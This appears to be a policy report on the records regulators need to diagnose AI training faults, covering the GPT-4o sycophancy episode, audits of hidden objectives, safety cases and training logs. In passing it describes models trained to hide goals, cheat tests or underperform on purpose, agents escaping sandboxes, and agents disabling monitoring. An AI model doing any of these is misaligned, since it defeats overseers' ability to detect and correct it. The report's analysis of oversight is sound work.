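
With 500 questions per language, the model could miss up to 25 in each and still pass. A model with a true error rate of 8 percent would pass in a given language less than one time in a hundred, while one with a rate of 3 percent would nearly always pass. If the model supports 40 languages, pharmacists have to mark 20,000 answers, which takes about 330 hours at a minute each. Paying for that work would still cost very little compared with training a leading model.

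The second and third sentences of the order are meant to prevent a provider from meeting the target by making the model refuse everything, or by hiding the fault behind a filter that other firms' products wouldn't have. Writing them required knowing that these are common ways for a fix to go wrong, so an order that names a result does take some diagnostic knowledge. But that knowledge is about models in general, and an office can build it up from one case to the next.

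### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a good test of this because the company published two accounts of it within a week. None of the duties applied yet, but the table assumes that all of them did and that GPT-4o was a model with systemic risk.

| Record | What it would probably have held before release | What it would probably have held afterwards | What it would have helped with |
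|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, if OpenAI considered it a key choice | The same, until OpenAI revised it | A lead on the cause |
| Model Report | The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, but no test of it | Little more, unless the change undermined the argument about systemic risk | A standard for judging |
| SB 53 transparency report | Nothing, unless the update counted as a substantial modification | Nothing | Nothing |
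| System card | Nothing, because OpenAI wrote these for big launches | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident report | Nothing | Nothing, unless a user suffered serious harm | Evidence of a defect, if there was harm |
| Answer to a request for information | Nothing, because nobody outside knew what to ask | Test results, the list of changes, and testers' remarks if anyone had written them down | Judging, and part of the cause |

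(SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to the text in AGORA, but a flattering chatbot wouldn't qualify.)

Before release, none of these records would have shown that the model was sycophantic, because OpenAI hadn't measured it. The company had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its deployment tests didn't include sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A regulator reading the file would have found a standard in the Model Spec but no evidence that the model departed from it.

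OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Their concern was the closest thing to evidence. A written note of it wouldn't have been enough to judge the model, but it could have been reason to ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them. A second reader might have noticed that the model agreed with the user in all of them.

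The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its automated tests and user trial overrule the testers. OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over such impressions from testers, even when the other results look good. I expect a written record of the disagreement would help a regulator more in judging the company's decision than in judging the model, because it would show that the company knew of a doubt and chose not to pursue it.

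The model was easy to judge after release, because anyone could have described 200 bad plans to the new and old versions and counted the approving replies from each. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving acceptably.

The cause took longer to identify, and OpenAI's explanation changed during the week. OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second account, on 2 May, it gave an early assessment that a combination of changes had caused the flattery, including some that concerned memory and fresher data. It also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

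A regulator that had read only the first account might have ordered OpenAI to remove the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. If the second account is right, the other changes might still have caused some of the flattery. OpenAI would also have lost a signal it describes as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To find out which changes mattered, someone would have to train the model with different combinations of them. If there were five changes, testing every combination would take 32 versions.

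OpenAI didn't need any of this to stop the harm. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A regulator could have ordered the same thing knowing only that the new version was worse than the old one. Unlike most corrections, restoring an old version has side effects that are mostly known in advance, because people have already used it. But a rollback only works if an earlier version is acceptable, and in the medicines case the previous model might have the same fault.

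### What outsiders need for a diagnosis

If a regulator wants to find a cause itself, the best evidence of what it would need comes from experiments in which some researchers hide something in a model and others look for it. Anthropic ran the best known of these in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues). The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the software that scores answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because the documents had described the software as giving higher scores to recipes that contained it.

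Four teams that knew nothing of this investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to the difference in access, since a team with the weights and training data succeeded while the team that could only send the model questions did not. Knowing the objective also matters for correction. The model exploited flaws it had only read about, so someone who knew the objective could predict behaviour that the training had never rewarded. Someone who had noticed only the chocolate might have trained that away and left the model's other behaviour unchanged.

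Only one of the four teams failed, and the teams may have differed in skill. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers had planted one objective on purpose, whereas the GPT-4o update may have gone wrong because of several ordinary changes at once.

A follow-up study makes the case for access to weights look weaker. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess it. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses at its behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many plain-text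 openings for the target to continue. That tool needs no access to the weights. Tools that looked inside the model helped in some cases but did worse overall.

The two results may be compatible. None of the tools in AuditBench let the agent search the training data, and such searches may explain much of the 2025 result. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might learn more from the weights. AuditBench also tested for what each model did, not which part of its training had caused it, so it provides more evidence about finding defects than about tracing them. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, where questioning the models was not enough.

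The success rate depended greatly on how the developer had trained the model. When the model had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the success rate averaged 22 percent across tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. If an outsider tests a model without knowing how it was trained and finds nothing, they can't easily tell whether the model has no hidden behaviour or the test missed it.

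Having the evidence was often not enough either. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool showed that the model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, summaries directly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. OpenAI's testers had made nearly the opposite mistake, noticing the tone but missing the sycophancy. An official with a complete file could easily make either mistake.

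Goyal and colleagues measured more directly how far one resource can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, their access to the audited model's internals, and the number of questions they could ask. More questions and larger auditors helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. The audited models in the first two tasks were small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a leading language model. It is still plausible that a regulator can measure a model's behaviour by asking many questions, but needs internal access if it suspects the company of doctoring the answers.

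*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies similar reasoning to investigations after an incident. In its example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, or a hidden instruction in its input. The model's provider can check its own training data. The financial firm can replay its logs but can't inspect the model. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs, so it reaches conclusions with much less confidence. The provider may also update the model without notice, and then nobody else can reproduce the behaviour.

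This is an analysis of what each party could do, not an experiment. The AI Office has the legal power to put itself in the provider's position, but it is less certain that it will do so in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside assessors' access to training data, source code and internal test results is "currently highly limited". Goyal and colleagues report that, for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The AI Office wouldn't have to accept such terms, but it would have to find people with the skills to use greater access.

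### Orders that name only a result

American car recalls have worked this way for decades. When a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must tell the owners and fix it without charge. The manufacturer designs the remedy, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) judges whether it is adequate.

Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road, is the closest case to an AI model. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and concluded that the system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. The remedy was a software update, sent over the internet, that added more warnings and checks on the driver.

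In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy after cars with the update had continued to crash and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The agency could learn all this without knowing how to write driver-assistance software, but the following month it also asked Tesla how it had developed the fix and tested its effect on drivers' behaviour. An authority that leaves the method to the manufacturer may still need records of how the manufacturer tested the fix, though not of why the original design failed.

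One objection is that this process leaves the developer in charge of correcting its own mistake. The developer chooses the remedy, knows more about it than anyone who will check it, and has an incentive to prefer the cheapest change that passes. An AI developer can even train its model on questions like the ones in the test. The Tesla case gives the objection some support, because people were driving cars with the questioned remedy while the agency worked out whether it was good enough.

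I think the objection identifies a real danger but is mostly wrong about the alternative. If the AI Office prescribed a change to the reward signals, the company would still carry it out and know more than the office about its effects, and it could blame the office if the change failed. If the office instead orders a result, the company remains responsible until the model passes, and the office keeps control of the test questions, the deadline and access to the market. Under its rules, the European Commission can also reopen a closed case if the measures prove ineffective, if the provider breaks a binding commitment, or if the decision rested on misleading information.

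The reply depends on having a test that is cheap to run, hard to game and safe to fail. There is one for the medicines fault, and there was one for the GPT-4o update once somebody thought of measuring sycophancy. It is much harder to devise one for an agent that might break out of its test environment. The test would have to show that no agent will escape, and a few hundred runs without an escape are little evidence of that when a company runs thousands of agents every day. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after July, and another agent got out in September. Even without a diagnosis, the regulator can order the company to stop running such a model, but it can't tell from a test when it would be safe to start again, because that depends on understanding why the agents tried to escape.

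## Records that would hold more diagnostic knowledge

The records the law now requires are a poor source for the explanation a regulator may want before it lets a company restart a dangerous model. Staff mostly write them around release, when they have forgotten the failed attempts and already know which choices worked. Most proposals for better records would have engineers write sooner, while they are still unsure, or bring in an outsider who can ask for the evidence.

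| Record | Who writes it | When | What it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | The engineers running the training | As they work | Changes, restarts, failed attempts, passing doubts | Engineers leave out what seems obvious to them |
| Safety case | The developer's research and safety staff | Before a training run or a release | The argument for going ahead, and its assumptions | Staff who want to go ahead fit the argument to the conclusion |
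| Bank-style documentation | The model's builders, for colleagues who did not build it | During development, with updates | Purpose, assumptions, limits | It presupposes that somebody understands how the model works |
| Audit report | An outside auditor | At intervals, or after an incident | Whether the other records are true and complete | The auditor may confirm that a useless record is accurate |
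| Agent transcript | Software, automatically | Continuously | Each step that an AI agent takes | Nobody can read it all, and the agent's stated reasons may mislead |

### Notes kept during training

The best-known training log is from 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, along with the logbook engineers kept during its pretraining. The run took about two months on nearly 1,000 chips, and hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts.

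When the training error shot up, as it did repeatedly, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and restarted, and the run recovered. They had noticed that these failures coincided with a spike in the values inside the model's last layer, so they looked for a saved copy from which those values would fall again. They once tried a simpler method of adjusting the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

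Someone investigating the finished model could learn from Meta's pretraining log that the settings changed partway through training, roughly when, and that one obvious alternative had already failed. They would also know which saved copies of the model to compare. A summary written at release would probably mention only that the team had adjusted the learning rate. But problems in pretraining show up in numbers that engineers can monitor, and no such number jumps if a chat model stops giving people warnings in Polish.

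A log of reinforcement learning would have to include impressions too. The engineer on the medicines model might have written:

> I saved a copy, then raised the brevity weight from 0.2 to 0.3. The answers are much tighter, but a few of the medical ones look thin to me, and I can't say why. I'm carrying on.

This record takes a minute to write. It gives an investigator a date, a suspicion and two copies of the model to test against each other, which in this case is enough to find the missing warnings in an afternoon. It doesn't identify the cause, which the engineer didn't know.

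Some open projects now publish this kind of material. Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes training SmolLM3, a small language model. About a tenth of the way through, the model was scoring worse than an even smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team compared the two runs and came to suspect the way it had split each layer's work across several chips. The chips had all started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. The team fixed the bug and restarted training from scratch. It could find the fault because it had a record of the earlier model's scores at the same stage and knew which differences it had already tested separately.

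Marin, an open project that started at Stanford in 2025, has its researchers post what they plan to try, and why, before they run an experiment. This guards against a common weakness of rationales, which is that people write them after they know the result.

Logs still leave out the settings that everyone on a team takes for granted, a failure Collins would recognise. Engineers write logs for colleagues on the next shift, who share their shorthand and habits. A developer training a commercial model also has far more to hide than Hugging Face or Stanford, so its log will be harder to get.

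### Safety cases for training runs

Companies have usually written safety cases about finished systems. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024 and estimated that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines, as the blogger thezvi outlines them in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, include reviews of the training data, an analysis of earlier runs, written dissents or "pre-mortems", sign-off by senior leaders, a complete list of remaining risks, and root-cause investigations after incidents.

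The dissents seem the most promising of these for capturing tacit knowledge. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and write down why. They don't have to prove anything, so the engineer with a bad feeling about the medical answers could have recorded it there, and a colleague might have added that all the safety examples were in English. The analysis of earlier runs matters nearly as much because it would include failed experiments.

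The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the medicines fault came from a shortage of Polish text in pretraining, a safety case of this kind might never mention it. thezvi, who calls the guidelines a good aspirational list, wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at something misaligned as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, presumably because the list may omit the dangerous one.

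By November, OpenAI had gone from proposing safety cases to using them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document also reports that the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good safety case yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme where a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and he expects that they would end up approving dangerous work.

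Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains part of the difficulty. A safety engineer first draws a boundary around the system to settle which risks the designer must answer for, then specifies the conditions under which the system has to be safe. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. Engineers can define both the boundary and the conditions for a braking system. The provider of the medicines model would have to decide whether the pharmacy chain's chatbot is inside the boundary, and the conditions of use include more or less anything a person might type in 40 languages.

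Westover's objection is strong against using safety cases to decide whether a model may go ahead. It is weaker against using them as records, because an argument can fail to show that a model is safe and still contain the assumption that explains a later fault. But using a safety case to decide whether a run continues can make it a worse record, because the people who want the run to continue have a reason to leave out their most awkward assumption. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting staff file dissents separately from the main argument, and by keeping those dissents whatever the leadership decides.

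### The bank supervisors' standard

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked for documentation detailed enough that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by competent people who are independent of the builders and influential enough to get something changed.

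This is a better standard than a word limit because it depends on what a reader can do with the document. A bank can test its document by giving it to an analyst from another department. If the credit model weighs 15 facts about an applicant, the analyst can follow the calculation, rebuild the model and see what happens when a fact is missing.

Nobody, including its developers, can follow a large language model like that, so any AI company would fail a literal version of the test. A workable version would check whether an outsider could follow the model's development: what the team changed, in what order, what it expected and what it saw. The provider of the medicines model could meet that standard with a decent log, but probably not with its entry in the Model Documentation Form, however carefully written.

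### What an auditor adds

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers' records unverified. Illinois's SB 315 and new California laws on auditors addressed that gap in 2026. Florida's attorney general sought quicker action in late September, thezvi reports, by asking a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. Not every developer opposes state rules. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI will keep supporting state safety legislation until Congress acts.

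An audit makes a record more valuable even if the auditor reads very little of it. Suppose a training log has 1,000 entries and a tenth of them don't match the files from the runs they describe. An auditor who checks 30 entries at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch. Engineers who know this have a reason to write accurate entries, and an official who later reads an entry on the brevity reward can rely on it without repeating the check.

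But it is much easier to check whether a log is true than whether it is useful. An auditor could confirm that the medicines provider based its choices on "current industry practice", and the sentence would still be uninformative. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in older industries. It cites research on Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that people strategically overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while the formal compliance procedures carried on. Kierans and colleagues prefer the example of aviation, where the standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. Traceability lets an auditor start from a requirement and find the code and tests that belong to it. In a trained model, no particular weights correspond to the requirement to warn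 about dangerous medicines, so the auditor could trace it only to the training examples, the rewards and the tests.

An auditor also needs a standard for what a good log contains, and nobody has settled one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, says it wants to help work out best practice that could later become formal standards. It notes that risks now emerge during development, but it isn't seeking to mandate anything. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If the companies write the standard for logs, they will be tempted to make it match what they already record.

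### When agents do the developing

All of this assumes that an engineer made the change and could have written about it. But by Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. When an agent adjusts a reward signal, it leaves a transcript of what it read, ran and changed, usually with its reasons, which is more than any engineer would write down. An investigator of the medicines fault could search every transcript for the brevity weight and find the step that increased it.

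Transcripts take a long time to read. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files from the July attack would take a single reader nearly 30 working weeks, and they came from one board in one test. Searching helps only if the investigator knows what to search for. Companies therefore use other models to read transcripts as they are produced. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it was expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and its September guidelines call for live monitoring that can alert a person on call and pause a run automatically.

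The transcripts also have to be preserved. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can edit them later. Such storage protects only what reaches it, so it can't recover what an agent did after switching off the monitoring, which some of OpenAI's agents were able to do.

A more basic problem is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted as it did, especially if training rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable. OpenAI therefore advises developers to hide the reasoning from automated graders. It accidentally let graders see the reasoning during some of the training for recent models, and wrote an analysis of the consequences.

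That analysis offers a rare chance to see an outsider judge a real training fault from a developer's written record. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's account. It also thanks many OpenAI and Redwood staff for discussions that substantially informed it. So even a specialist with a document written for publication relied partly on conversation, as the laser builders had relied on the telephone.

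Staff may meanwhile come to know less. An engineer who tries three brevity weights remembers that the highest one produced thin medical answers, but an engineer who only approves an agent's finished report sees just the weight the agent chose. A simple remedy would be to have a person write two or three sentences on each change to the training process that an agent proposes, including what the person expects to get worse. This would slow the agents down, and companies use agents to save time.

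### What fuller records cost

Keeping a daily log would take little working time. If 50 engineers each spend ten minutes a day on it, the company loses about one engineer's work, or 2 percent of the team's time. Collecting and summarising the entries for an official would take longer, but the official could ask for the raw log instead.

Trade secrets are a bigger worry with a log than with any form. A competitor who stole a log would get the failures as well as the final recipe and could skip months of experiments. Westover points out that AI companies' security isn't great and that nation states could steal their methods. A second copy at the AI Office would give thieves another target. It would be safer to leave the log with the company, in storage the company can't alter, and have officials read it there.

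The hardest drawback to avoid is that such records can be used against a company in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes published legal advice warning companies that when an engineer notices a possible defect and emails his supervisor, the email may later implicate the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing a risk internally. Engineers who know this may leave their doubts out of the log without being told to.

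Kierans and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, and common practice is no defence. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one either. A company that can show what it knew and what precautions it took can more easily prove that it was careful. They rely on a study of nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability.

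Both arguments are plausible because they concern different records. The engineer's note about thin medical answers helps the company if it led to a test in Polish and a repair, but it is the best evidence against the company if everybody ignored it and a woman in Kraków died. The company doesn't know beforehand which will happen, and its lawyers' job is to consider the second case. The argument from self-interest should therefore persuade companies that intend to follow up their engineers' doubts, but it offers little to the others, whose logs a regulator has more reason to want.

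One way around this problem is to split the log. Software can record settings, restarts and saved copies automatically, so those records don't depend on engineers' candour. Engineers' impressions could go in a separate part with some legal protection. Kierans and colleagues suggest a broader arrangement, modelled on American nuclear law, that caps the liability of certified companies. That would lower the financial risk of being honest, but it wouldn't limit the harm itself, as they acknowledge about the nuclear cap.

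### The case for a broad duty

Casper and colleagues' main argument starts from companies' control over the evidence. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. If policymakers wait for evidence of danger before they regulate, and companies decide what evidence to release, policymakers may never get the evidence they are waiting for.

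Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a required nutrition label is the second. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, since labels produce evidence and cost little. Nine of the 15 goals the paper lists for the second kind of rule are duties to document something, such as risk assessments, security measures or shutdown procedures.

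Two further goals are meant to keep the paperwork from becoming a formality. Authorities would get the documents without redactions, and courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The second rule could be quite effective, though none of the seven jurisdictions examined in February 2025 had it. If three rival developers had tested their medical answers in every language they supported, the medicines provider would find it hard to call its own English-only tests reasonable. Keeping a thin log, which is the safe choice today, would also become risky.

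Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that these duties are burdensome by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what they require. They also say that documents would lead to stricter laws, as some fear, only if the contents persuaded people. Both replies are reasonable. The main weakness for this report's purposes is that none of the nine duties covers the history of a training run. A developer could fulfil all nine and still have no record of its trials of the brevity reward.

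*Catastrophic Liability* proposes records closer to what a diagnostician needs. Kierans and colleagues want companies to document unexpected behaviour during training, as well as their decisions to trade off one risk against another and the reasons for them. They draw on medicine, where courts struggle to tell a doctor's error from a software fault, and conclude that disclosure at release isn't enough if the cause of a failure lies in how developers built the system.

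EU law, however, delivers less of this than they claim. The AI Office's power to demand documents is in Article 91 of the AI Act. They write that Article 55(2) obliges providers of models with systemic risk to give the Office full access to internal documents on request, but that paragraph lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The AI Office can ask for an existing training log if it can connect the log to a legal duty, but Article 55 doesn't oblige anyone to keep one.

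### A test with a planted fault

People can measure how useful a record is for finding faults. Researchers could adapt the experiments with hidden objectives to test records by planting a fault, giving outsiders the record, and counting how often they find the cause.

Suppose a team trains 20 small chat models, each with one of five possible causes of missing warnings, such as a reward for brevity or a lack of Polish medical text. A separate organiser hides the cause among dozens of routine instructions, so the engineers who keep the records don't know which decision will lead to missing warnings. The organiser then gives the models to three groups of outside investigators with similar skills. The first group also gets a completed Model Documentation Form for each model, the second gets the full training logs, and the third gets only the models.

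If the investigators with the form identify six causes out of 20, that is weak evidence that the form helped, because people guessing among five options would do at least as well about one time in five. If those with the log identify 13, they have learned something from it. The team's own engineers should try too, relying on memory instead of the log. If they identify 17, the difference of four is a rough measure of the knowledge the log did not convey.

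Each investigator should name the cause and predict how removing it will affect answer length and refusals of harmless requests, because diagnostic knowledge includes both. Small models take little enough compute that the team can retrain all 20 and compare the results with the predictions.

Planted faults are simpler than real ones, which may have several causes at once, and engineers who know they are in an experiment will keep better notes than usual. A developer could avoid both problems by using an old, unpublished fault that its own engineers have already solved. It would give outsiders the records as they stood the day before the fault was solved and see whether they could find the cause. Large models may also behave differently from small ones, which only tests on real cases could show.

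The organiser could repeat the test with parts of the record removed. If investigators find faults just as well without a section, engineers can stop writing it, unless it serves another purpose, and spend the time on the log.
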